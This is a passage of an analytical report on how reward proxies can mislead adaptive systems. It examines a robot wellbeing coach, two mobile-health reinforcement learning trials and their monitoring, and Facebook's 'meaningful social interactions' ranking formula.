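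The scripted sessions also show how the reward could mislead. Laughter was more often a sign of discomfort than of enjoyment, so a robot rewarded for laughter could be rewarded when people felt awkward. In the last week, when people did the exercise they found hardest, their silences grew longer and they touched their faces more. The researchers took this as a possible sign of deeper reflection, which a reward based on talking would not count.

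### What the wellbeing scores support

Before and after the four weeks, participants completed Ryff's Psychological Well-being Scale, a questionnaire about how people judge their lives and themselves. Scores rose significantly on four of its six parts, with the median going from 5 to 13 for personal growth, from 8 to 17 for positive relations with others, from 7 to 14 for purpose in life and from 8 to 13 for self-acceptance. Scores for autonomy and the sense of managing one's surroundings did not change significantly.

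These are large changes on a much better measure of wellbeing than smiles or talking time. The questionnaire was never part of the reward, so the robot had not learned to raise the scores directly. The changes support the claim that this group felt better about their lives after four weeks of coaching, but they do not show that the robot, or its learning, caused the improvement. The exercises might have worked equally well on paper, and people who volunteer for a wellbeing study may expect to feel better.

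The scripted robots at the same company had produced no significant improvement, which is some reason to credit VITA. But VITA added ChatGPT as well as learning, and one of the four exercises was new. The researchers could have isolated the effect of learning by randomly assigning employees to the adaptive robot or to an otherwise identical one with a fixed network. Even without a second group, they could have checked whether the people whose rewards rose most also gained most in wellbeing, but they report no such analysis.

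The more recent *Adapting Virtual Agent Interaction Style with Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Affective Engagement* (Tamantini, Umbrico and colleagues, 2025) did include a comparison. Twenty people answered a questionnaire, either on an ordinary screen or with a talking virtual agent. The agent learned whether to sound enthusiastic or neutral from how positive or negative each person's facial expression was. It adapted to individuals, but the two groups reported no significant difference in their experience. The groups were small, and even a significant difference could have come from the agent's voice instead of its learning.

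### What the employees said

Many employees liked VITA. Several felt it had listened to them, and one said he would be more "sincere" with it about a bad day than with a colleague. Others said it understood their words but showed no empathy.

*Appropriateness of LLM-equipped Robotic Well-being Coach Language in the Workplace* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2024) describes the complaints in more detail, using interviews with the same 17 people and a focus group with 11 of them. One woman told the robot that she had been dancing, and it asked about technique instead of how dancing made her feel. She compared another session to a "job interview". A man who had played some guitar felt pressured when the robot asked how many times a week he practised.

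The robot could not have learned to avoid these questions. Questions about technique and about feelings both counted as follow-up questions, and ChatGPT chose which kind to ask. Training the network could only change how often the robot asked follow-up questions.

Everyone in the focus group objected to a scenario in which the robot responds to an example by asking for another and giving them 30 seconds to think of it. They said this would make them feel ignored or rushed, and some wanted the robot to explore the first example further. The network could have learned to avoid asking for another example, since that was one of the three steps it chose between, but the reward would discourage it only if the request made people talk less or look less happy.

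### What the supervisors could see and change

Two researchers monitored the sessions from another room. A filter checked both the employee's words and ChatGPT's replies for inappropriate content. If the employee's words triggered it, the robot would tell them their answer was "very inappropriate", end the session and say it was calling a researcher. The filter's categories included self-harm, so an employee who confided thoughts of hurting themselves could have received this response.

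The researchers had also limited the robot in advance to three steps and eight turns, and placed scripted sentences around ChatGPT's. These limits prevented endless sessions and made offensive remarks less likely. To detect a gradual shift towards whatever made people talk longest, someone would have had to study the robot's choices over several weeks. The software logged every choice and reward, and the researchers could have rewritten the reward formula or restored the original network between sessions. They did not describe a rule for when to do so, and they reported no such change during the study.

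One of VITA's automatic monitors failed. It was meant to detect "interaction ruptures", moments when the robot makes a mistake or the person feels awkward. The researchers had chosen a version that raised few false alarms, because a human coach advised that reacting to an imaginary problem could be harmful. In earlier tests, that version had missed nearly half of the ruptures.

In the workplace, the detector found no ruptures. The researchers checked five randomly chosen videos and found an average of about three ruptures per session, mostly brief interruptions or delays. If those videos were typical, the detector missed about 200 ruptures in the 68 sessions. The robot also used the detector's output as one of eleven numbers for choosing its next step, so it made those choices without a signal that ruptures had occurred.

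### A mood app and a video recommender

VITA's designers chose signals that they thought might reflect a good conversation, whereas *pH-RL* (el Hassouni, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2021) explicitly rewarded engagement. Its system was used in MoodBuster, an app with an online course for low mood. Three times a day, it chose whether to send the user an encouraging, informative or affirming message, or none. Half of its reward was based on messages, apparently the fraction the user had read, and half on how many times the user had rated their mood that day.

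The reward did not depend on how people rated their mood. The system received the same reward whether someone entered the lowest mood three times or the highest. Rewarding use is defensible if the course works, since people have to use it to benefit. But if everyone's mood had sunk while they kept using the app, nothing in the reward would have led the system to change its messages.

The researchers tested the system for three weeks on 27 people not selected for depression. Messages were random in the first week, and the system chose them after that. The average evening reward per person fell from 1.20 in week 1 to 0.93 in week 3. Leaving out inactive users raises the week 3 figure to 1.40, and the researchers conclude that the system increased use of the app. But the week 1 figure still includes people who later stopped, so the comparison favours week 3. The fall from 1.20 to 0.93 doesn't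 show that the messages failed either, because the researchers had told some participants to stop.

*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) describes a video recommender that does include emotion in its reward. The recommender normally shows whichever video the user is most likely to watch. After three or more days of negative or neutral emotion, a reinforcement learning system takes over. Its reward is the sum of engagement, a bonus when the user's emotion improves from negative to neutral or positive, and a bonus for changes in behaviour that seem to lead to better emotions.

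However, the recommender infers emotions from use. It labels frequent interaction and steady viewing "happy", and passive use with little engagement "disappointed". It labels a sharp drop in engagement "stressed", so a real user who put the phone away to spend the evening with friends might appear to need help. The behaviour most strongly linked to happiness the next day includes more time watching and scrolling. All three parts of the reward can therefore rise when people use the service more.

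Jain and colleagues tested the recommender on 1,000 simulated users. It reduced the average number of days with negative emotions from 5.22 to 2.14 out of 30, while the engagement reward fell by only 2.25%. When they removed the emotional bonus in a separate test, the number of negative days rose only from 14.98 to 15.45. They do not explain why simulated users had about 15 negative days with the full system in this test and about two in the other. No real person used the recommender, so nobody could check whether the users it labelled happy felt that way.

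## Two health trials in which staff monitored the learning algorithm

The pH-RL system earned its reward when people used a mood app, whatever mood they reported. Two American clinical trials allow a comparison between that kind of reward and one based on the behaviour the designers wanted to improve. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, describe how staff watched over both. (A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a health programme, usually an app, that adjusts its support to a person's current situation.)

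Oralytics was a trial to improve tooth-brushing among 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles, who each took part for 70 days between September 2023 and July 2024. MiWaves was a trial to help 122 people aged 18 to 25 cut down on cannabis, which they were using at least three times a week. They each took part for 30 days between March and May 2024. In both trials, a reinforcement learning algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt to each participant's phone. Other software picked the content at random, so the algorithm could learn when to send a prompt but not which prompt to send.

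### Seconds of brushing, minus a penalty

Oralytics participants used an electric toothbrush with sensors. An hour before their usual brushing times, the algorithm chose whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on their brushing or news of a gift. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, give the reward as

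*R* = *Q* − *C*

*Q* is the quality of the brushing that follows, measured in seconds and capped at 180. *C* is the penalty for prompting, which is zero if the algorithm sends nothing. If it sends a prompt, *C* rises by a fixed amount when the person has both brushed well and received many prompts over the past week. It rises by another fixed amount when recent prompts exceed a separate threshold, however well the person has brushed.

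Suppose each penalty is 15 seconds (an invented figure). A prompt followed by 100 seconds of brushing then gets a reward of 100 if the person has had few prompts lately, but only 70 if both penalties apply. People who receive too many prompts may find them a burden or stop noticing them, and the penalties account for this harm because it would not show up in the next brushing session.

The researchers left this penalty out of their primary analysis, which concerns the effect of prompts on brushing quality. The software therefore saved the raw sensor data as well as the reward (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*).

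Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, found evidence that the algorithm had learned about its reward. It came to predict a benefit from evening prompts to people who had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It came to predict no benefit from morning prompts to people who already brushed for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. The researchers compared these patterns with 500 simulated trials in which prompts had no effect in the situation concerned. Another pattern that had looked like learning was probably due to chance. The researchers left the trial's health results to a later analysis.

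### Why MiWaves rewarded engagement

The MiWaves app prompted participants every morning and evening to complete a check-in about cannabis, sleep and other habits. The algorithm then decided whether to send a message, which might suggest a cannabis-free activity. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Reward | What the participant did |
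|---|---|
| 0 | Did not open the app or complete the check-in |
| 1 | Browsed the app for more than 10 seconds but did not complete the check-in |
| 2 | Completed the check-in and said they had not thought about or used any of the app's ideas |
| 3 | Completed the check-in and said they had |

The amount of cannabis a person reported did not affect this score. The algorithm would score 3 for someone who was smoking more than ever but had thought about one of the app's suggestions, and 0 for someone who had given up cannabis and forgotten about the app. It used each person's latest cannabis report only to help decide whether to send them a message.

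The researchers state that they assumed more engagement would lead to less cannabis use. As with the mood app, this assumption is defensible if the advice works, and the top score at least requires some contact with the advice. In *reBandit*, a design paper from before the trial, Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) give a second reason to reward engagement, which is that researchers need it to assess afterwards whether an intervention worked. In MiWaves, the daily cannabis reports came from the check-ins, so participants who stopped checking in also stopped supplying this evidence. Rewarding low reported use would also have been flawed, because the algorithm might have scored higher when people skipped check-ins on their worst days.

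The 0–3 score contains no penalty for prompting, but according to the design paper, the team adjusted the reward used for learning to account for delayed effects such as burden. The deployed algorithm also usually withheld messages that were predicted to make no difference, sending them with a probability of about 0.3. The probability of sending any message had to stay between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Whether engagement tracked cannabis use

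The published results do not settle whether the assumption was right. *It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants engaged with 77% of check-ins. Of the 112 people who completed the final survey, 34 said without being asked that the app had made them more aware of their behaviour. One wrote that having to report cannabis use every morning "definitely prompted me to cut down". But the paper does not report a measured change in cannabis use, or compare the change between people who engaged more and those who engaged less.

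The trial mainly tested whether people would use the app and like it. A copy of its registry entry on the website Syfrah lists two primary outcomes, the percentage of participants who downloaded the app and the percentage who rated it positively. The trial could succeed on both even if participants' cannabis use did not fall.

Researchers studying a different cannabis app did test the link between engagement and outcomes. *Correlates of Engagement and Associations With Outcomes* (2026) examines whether young people with a first episode of psychosis did better if they completed more of a harm-reduction app's six modules. According to a summary in CED Clinic's *Cannabis Harm Reduction in First-Episode Psychosis*, no level of completion had a statistically significant link with better outcomes after adjustment for other differences. Only 46 people had been assigned the app, so the study could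 easily have missed a real benefit. The result neither supports nor refutes the MiWaves assumption.

### Alerts, dashboards and fallbacks

The monitoring system sorted problems by severity. A red problem needs an immediate response because it harms participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, as when someone receives far too many prompts. A yellow problem interferes with the algorithm's ability to learn or choose actions, for example because data are missing. A green problem is an incident that staff must document so that later analyses can account for it.

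Oralytics was set to raise an alert if a participant received a prompt at every opportunity for seven days, or at none. MiWaves used a stricter limit, checking whether a participant had received a message at more than 80% of opportunities, or had gone without one at more than 80%. It also checked whether more than 80% of active participants had received a message at the same decision point, or more than 80% had not, and whether any probability fell outside 0.2 to 0.8.

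When the software detected a problem, it emailed the staff and reported whether a fallback had taken over. Every day, Oralytics staff also checked a dashboard that showed how many prompts each participant was due to receive and any scheduling errors. MiWaves staff received a daily email with the number and proportion of messages sent to each person over the past week.

Fallbacks kept both trials running when something broke. Every morning, the Oralytics algorithm drew up a schedule for the full 70 days, which each phone could follow if it lost contact with the server. If the algorithm could not build a schedule from its learned rules, it sent each prompt with a probability of one half. MiWaves did the same with its messages when its algorithm failed to make a decision. Both systems excluded corrupted data from learning, and MiWaves kept its previous decision rules if an update failed.

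### The faults they caught

The 2024 monitoring paper by Trella and colleagues and their account of the Oralytics deployment describe the main faults.

| Trial | Fault | Consequence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | Algorithm went offline twice | No new schedules for 23 people in November and 24 in January | Phones used saved schedules until the team restarted it |
| Oralytics | Algorithm failed to read its database three times | No personalised schedules for one, one and five people | Random prompts |
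| Oralytics | App data missing or unreadable | Two people affected, over eight days in total | Data left out of learning |
| Oralytics | Server did not wait for all the schedules | Some people received blank schedules | Fixed the next business day |
| MiWaves | Algorithm had no notice that staff had removed fraudulent participants | Some people received decisions intended for others | Fixed within a day |
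| MiWaves | Participants changed time zone and missed a check-in | Data missing at under 3% of decision points | Data left out of learning |
| MiWaves | Algorithm lost track of the time of day | Decisions used the wrong context | Fixed within two business days |
| MiWaves | Computer ran short of memory twice | Server malfunctioned and algorithm crashed | More memory and a new red alert |

Staff discovered the blank schedules when they noticed that very few participants had prompts on their apps. The algorithm itself was working correctly, so having a person look at what participants would receive was more useful here than checking the algorithm. The new memory alert later went off once, and the team added more memory. Despite the monitoring system, an engineering fault made the data from 7 of the 79 Oralytics participants unusable.

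Neither trial recorded an alert for too many or too few prompts, which is a little surprising for MiWaves. Its algorithm decided 14 times a week whether to message each participant, and the limits allowed 3 to 11 messages. If each decision had a 50% chance of producing a message, a participant would have fallen outside that range in about 1.3% of weeks, or roughly six times among 122 people over four weeks. Such weeks would be rarer if the algorithm strongly favoured mornings over evenings, or the reverse, but it would have been worth testing whether the alert worked.

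### Why a wrong reward would have set off no alarm

If MiWaves messages had brought people back to the app but also led them to use more cannabis by reminding them of it, the algorithm would have recorded higher rewards after messages and sent more of them. Every check would still have passed as long as the algorithm stayed within the limits on prompting. The data would have arrived in the right format, the updates would have finished on time and the daily email would have shown an ordinary number of messages.

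The software raised a yellow alert if a completed check-in lacked an answer to the cannabis question. None of the listed checks depended on the content of the answer, so a participant could have reported using more cannabis every day for a month without triggering any of them.

This gap follows from how Trella and colleagues define a malfunction. Their 2026 paper restricts problems with learning to "technological failures", such as malformed inputs, and excludes logical ones, such as a bad starting point. Their checks test whether the algorithm does what its designers specified. A wrong reward is part of that specification, so the checks would not catch it, and an algorithm that runs without faults will optimise it more effectively than one that crashes often.

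The limits on prompting are a partial exception, because they protect participants from excessive messages whatever the cause. If the algorithm had learned that constant messages raised engagement, the ceiling of 0.8 would have restrained it and the weekly check might have alerted staff. But staff could have seen only that it was sending many messages, and would still have had to work out that the reward was the cause.

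Complaints could have given a different kind of warning, but these two came in the final survey, after each participant's 30 days were over. One participant said that some messages had made them feel guilty, and another called the app's attempts to promote awareness "condescending". Ghosh and colleagues could still use these answers to improve the next version.

### What could have exposed it

MiWaves had already collected much of the evidence for a better test. Its algorithm chose partly at random whether to send a message and recorded the probability, so researchers can compare cannabis use after a message with cannabis use after no message. Because the algorithm sent messages more often in some situations than in others, researchers have to give more weight to choices that were unlikely at the time. They can then compare engagement in the same way. If messages raised engagement but did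 not reduce cannabis use, the reward was a poor guide, at least in the short term.

The trial was large enough to make this worthwhile. It had 7,320 decision points, and a 77% response rate would give about 5,640 cannabis reports. If the algorithm sent messages half the time and people reported using cannabis at 60% of check-ins (both invented figures), the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 percentage points. A harmful effect of 3 points would probably have been detectable by the end. With half the data, the standard error would be under 2 points, so staff could have detected a larger effect while the trial was running.

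Missing check-ins could mislead them, though. Someone who uses cannabis on 20 days out of 30 might report only half of those days, along with all 10 days without it, making reported use 50%. If the app persuades this person to report every day and cut down to 18 days, reported use rises to 60% although actual use has fallen. Reported use could also fall without a fall in actual use if messages make heavy users stop reporting. An independent measure of cannabis use, taken from everyone at fixed times whether or not they still used the app, would avoid both errors.

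Oralytics had an advantage because its toothbrush recorded the target behaviour whether or not people opened the app. But brushing time is still a proxy for healthy teeth. A dental examination would provide an independent check, although tooth decay develops so slowly that an examination after 70 days may not show a difference.

Neither trial had a comparison group. Randomising individual prompts can show their immediate effects, but not whether months of prompting leave people better off than having no app. The Oralytics researchers planned a randomised controlled trial as their next phase.

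Many clinical trials also have a data and safety monitoring board, a committee that reviews participants' safety and the quality of the data. Its members could question the reward itself, which an automatic check for malformed data cannot do. But they would need to see cannabis use broken down by whether people had received a message, because error reports and message counts would give them no reason to object.

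### Current guidance

*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) draws recommendations from these trials. Developers should test an algorithm on simulated people before release, and log every input, decision and update so that others can reconstruct what it did. They should also record every code change, monitor the system and prepare fallbacks. In one of the paper's examples, the algorithm in HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, sometimes had to use estimated step counts because the real ones arrived late. The software later overwrote the estimates, so researchers could not reconstruct some of the algorithm's decisions.

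The guidance takes the algorithm's objective as given, and mentions engagement as one possible objective. It says that whether the algorithm achieved its intended outcomes should be assessed after deployment, but largely leaves that analysis to other work. Good records make the analysis possible and can lead to a better reward in the next version, but too late to help the people who took part in the current trial.

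The guidance also advises against manual changes during a trial, because other scientists need to know exactly which treatment the participants received. Repairs are acceptable if the team documents them. The MiWaves developers corrected the time-of-day error while the trial was running and gave the new code its own version number. By contrast, switching the reward from engagement to cannabis use would have changed the treatment under study.

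Researchers can keep the algorithm fixed and still protect participants if they decide in advance what would make them stop. The MiWaves team could have registered a plan to check halfway through the trial whether cannabis use was clearly higher after messages than after no messages, and to stop the messages if it was. The decision to stop would then have depended on cannabis use, the outcome the trial was meant to improve.

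## Facebook's attempt to rank posts by meaningful interaction

Facebook said that its formula for ranking posts would improve users' wellbeing by favouring "meaningful social interactions". Employees questioned the formula almost from the start, and over the next three years they gathered evidence against several parts of it. In the health trials, by contrast, staff monitored whether the algorithms ran as designed but did not test whether the reward was right.

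The details are public because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) first reported on this change in *The Wall Street Journal*, and 17 news organisations later obtained redacted copies of the documents.

### The research Facebook cited

Shortly before the change, two Facebook researchers, Ginsberg and Burke (2017), set out the scientific case for it in *Hard Questions*. They argued that the effect of social media depends on how people use it, and distinguished passive use (reading or scrolling without interacting) from active use (messaging friends or commenting on their posts). In one experiment they cited, students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends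 on it. In a study Facebook conducted with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, people who exchanged more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The link was stronger when they talked with close friends.

This finding was narrower than "interaction is good for people". Ginsberg and Burke wrote that broadcasting status updates was not enough and people had to interact one-on-one. They also cited a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health. The Kraut result, as they describe it, is a correlation, so people who were already becoming less lonely may simply have written to their friends more.

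On 11 January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's product teams would switch from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected time on the site and some measures of engagement to fall. Mosseri (2018), who then ran the News Feed, Facebook's personalised list of posts, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that software would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and place those higher. This would leave less room for posts from publishers and businesses. Facebook would continue to demote "engagement bait", which goads people into commenting.

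The company also had a less publicised motive. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and employees feared that users might eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz describe an internal training video in which an employee cited both an "ethical duty" and business reasons for the change.

### How the aim became a score

Facebook's staff built the first version of this ranking system in little more than a month. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes how they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw this as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

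The staff also used experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and estimated how much this would increase posting. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting, which is a form of engagement. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society pointed out that the company, in its account of the survey, mentioned no questions about what the posts contained.

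For the first half of 2018, Facebook gave 1 point for a like and 5 for an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text. It gave 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare, and a comment qualified if it had at least five different words or symbols. Metz reports 15 points for a reply to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz report 5 for some replies and 30 for others. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

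Suppose a friend announces a new job and a stranger's political post starts an argument. The table shows how 100 viewers of each post might respond. The responses are invented, but the point values are Facebook's, and the friend's multiplier is assumed to be 1.

| Interaction | Points each | Friend's new job | Stranger's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 30 likes = 30 | 5 likes = 5 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 6 "love" = 30 | 20 "angry" = 100 |
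| Long comments | 30 | 3 comments = 90 | 20 comments = 600 |
| Total | | 150 | 705 |
| After the closeness multiplier | | 150 | 211.5 |

The argument scores higher even though the formula removes 70% of its points because it is between strangers. Most of its score comes from comments, and a comment earned 30 points whether it congratulated or insulted someone. The real feed also used thousands of other signals and predicted each user's responses separately, so this example shows only which kind of post the points favoured.

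The closeness multiplier had its own weakness, because it relied partly on Facebook friendship as a sign of closeness. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking had made this sign less reliable. The employee's reasoning was that a ranked feed hides dull posts, so adding a distant acquaintance has almost no downside, and friending someone then means only "I might conceivably care about something you share someday".

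### What publishers and political parties learned

Facebook's software could rank only what people had written, but publishers and political parties could see which posts spread and write more like them. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising it or arguing about race. He said articles on self-care and animals struggled to spread.

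Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found a similar pattern that November. Posts linking to BuzzFeed received more clicks when they had more negative comments. The researcher also examined 13 other popular publishers and sites, and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. The comments may not have caused the clicks, because a divisive subject can attract both.

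In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the ranking change. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

These are the parties' own accounts, and a party has reason to blame Facebook for its own negative campaigning. Hagey and Horwitz also cite an outside security firm, Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months. However, that period began in autumn 2017, before the ranking change, with clashes over Catalan independence that could explain the rise.

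Facebook also surveyed its users repeatedly in summer 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased. However, one internal memo reported that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and that users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Wellbeing was the stated purpose of the change, but the press accounts describe no comparison of users' wellbeing before and after it.

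### Who decided on reshares

Part of the formula predicted whether people further down a chain of reshares would comment on a post or share it again after a user passed it on. If they were likely to, the post was more likely to appear in that user's feed. Employees called this prediction "downstream MSI", short for "meaningful social interactions". It favoured posts expected to spread far beyond the author's friends, which is difficult to reconcile with the original aim.

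In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Early tests then showed that giving less weight to downstream predictions for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other kinds of post. According to her account of an April 2020 briefing, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not want to apply it broadly. She wrote that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

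This condition meant that changes meant to correct the disputed score were judged by that same score. If inflammatory reshares earn points, removing them lowers the total even when users are better off without them. A measure outside the formula, such as whether people thought their feeds had improved, could have shown whether a drop in the score was a real loss or only the removal of points that should never have counted.

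Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, describes how employees planned to test such changes. For one month, 3% of users in most of the countries Facebook rated at highest risk would receive one of three changes, and another 1% would serve as a comparison group. The changes were to slow posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, demote posts that had been reshared more than once, or remove the downstream prediction for all content. The team favoured these changes partly because they did not depend on software for recognising harmful posts, which worked poorly in many of these countries. Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and an employee reported that this reduced inflammatory content. The team planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation alongside MSI and the number of visits.

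In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company now thought the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

### Three years to stop rewarding anger

The best-documented correction is to the weight of the angry reaction. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that an employee warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2018 Facebook cut the value of every emoji reaction from five likes to four, but still gave anger and love the same weight.

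By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. The reaction was also ambiguous. Zuckerberg had once suggested in a public reply that users could click it to show they disliked a post, but the software would then show them more posts like it.

In July 2019 a proposal began to circulate to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like or to nothing. Another, later that year, would have kept "love" and "sad" at four likes each because they were safer. Facebook dropped the plan at the last minute. A staff member wrote afterwards that "the voice of caution won out", meaning that the company had decided not to value some emotions above others. One argument for this was an employee's earlier point that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against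 corrupt governments. Merrill and Oremus do not name the person who stopped the plan.

In 2020, after further research found that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts, the company cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes. In September it reduced the weight of "anger" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Employees had considered giving anger a value of 0.5, and Metz quotes a planning document in which they asked communications staff which figure was more "externally defendable".

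Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence", while their activity on the site did not change. The published accounts do not give the size of these reductions. Facebook also stopped counting one-character comments around this time, so the change to the angry reaction may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests the company could have made this correction earlier without losing engagement.

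With the new weights and no other changes, the argument in the example above would still outrank the friend's news, by 181.5 to 132. The argument's comments would score as many points as before.

Reason (2021) objected to the attention given to anger, because "love" had the same weight and users clicked it 11 billion times a week, against 429 million for "angry". At five points each, love would earn 55 billion points and anger about 2.1 billion, so the formula rewarded affection much more overall. But anger was concentrated on particular pages. A 2019 report cited by Nieman Lab (2021) found that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages, and that Fox News attracted the most anger. The weight on anger could have changed which political posts succeeded, even if it made little difference to the average feed.

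Facebook corrected the formula faster when the formula reduced use of the platform. In April 2018, employees found that relying on meaningful social interactions (MSI) was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. By the end of September, according to Metz, the company had identified 11 countries where it used a mix of MSI and more video.

The formula also weakened a safeguard that could halve the ranking score of a post Facebook's software classified as harmful. This worked for an average post, which scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few had reached a billion. Halving such a score left the post at the top of people's feeds. One employee called it a "scary thought" that "civic demotions" were not working.

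### Facebook's defence

Zuckerberg replied to the disclosures in an October 2021 note to employees, reprinted in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More* (2021). He said Facebook had made the change knowing people would spend less time on the site, because research suggested it was right for their wellbeing. He asked whether a company focused on profits over people would do that.

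The early evidence supports him on time spent. Internal tests in August 2018 found that time on the platform had declined, as the company had predicted. The better-known fall of about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, was in the last quarter of 2017 and followed earlier adjustments, including to video recommendations, rather than this change, according to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018). Metz also cites an internal note from November 2019 which reported that the change had increased time spent looking at the News Feed during 2018. Both findings could be right if people spent less time on Facebook as a whole but more of it in the feed.

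The change seems to have been meant at least partly to raise engagement. Facebook was willing to lose minutes of viewing, but its internal documents describe reversing the decline in comments as a goal. Zuckerberg wrote in early 2018 that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than time spent passively watching videos or reading news. Facebook could still have been sincere in its concern for wellbeing. It believed that the same change would serve both aims, so it had less reason to check whether the change was raising engagement without improving wellbeing.

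Zuckerberg also argued that Facebook had no reason to promote anger, because advertisers do not want to appear beside it. This is a good argument that the company did not want people to be angry, but it does not explain why Facebook would apply the fix for reshares broadly only if the fix did not materially reduce interactions.

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the *Journal* of quoting selectively. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, wrote that some proposals have drawbacks that outweigh the problems they solve, and that rejecting one does not mean ignoring research. This is fair in general, and a former employee who had become a critic chose which documents to disclose. But the change to the angry reaction does not fit his description well, because the company found no loss of activity when it finally made that change.

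Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff, argued that political polarisation had been rising in the United States for decades before social media, and that it had fallen in some countries where social media use is high. These trends are strong evidence against Facebook being the main cause of polarisation. The researchers made a narrower complaint, that the formula rewarded people for posting angrier material on Facebook.

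According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, users who saw posts in chronological order during the 2020 US election were not significantly less polarised than users who kept the ranked feed. The experiment lasted about three months, which may have been too short. It also could not test what the Polish party described, because parties and publishers were still writing for everyone else's ranked feed, so both groups saw posts shaped by the same incentives.

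### Active and passive use after more research

The distinction between active and passive use now looks much weaker than it did in 2017. Godard and Holtzman (2023), in *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health, wellbeing*, combined 141 studies with about 145,000 participants. Most of the correlations between either kind of use and 13 outcomes were below 0.10, so use accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Passive use was associated with worse emotional outcomes on social media in general, but not within social media groups.

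Valkenburg and colleagues reviewed 40 survey studies in *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being*. The studies used 36 different definitions of active and passive use, and most did not support the claim that active use improves wellbeing and passive use harms it. The reviewers suggested that future research consider what people see, who sent it and who is reading it. Facebook's formula barely distinguished between kinds of content when it awarded points for comments.

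An average can also hide differences between people. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020) found that about 46% of the adolescents it studied tended to feel better at moments when they had used social media passively, about 10% tended to feel worse, and the rest showed little or no link. Adolescents also felt better at moments when they had spent more time messaging, posting or sharing, which gives the active-use theory some support. Even so, the study offers little basis for demoting passive content in everybody's feed.

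### Demotions since 2025

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since removed one of the safeguards that operated alongside the ranking score. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported in 2025 that the company had stopped demoting viral hoaxes in the United States. Meta's own analyses had found that its detection software could reduce the reach of such hoaxes by more than 90%. Hoaxes there are now as eligible for promotion as true stories, so their spread depends more on what the ranking score rewards.

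## Asking users what they value: the Twitter audit and the signals platforms use now

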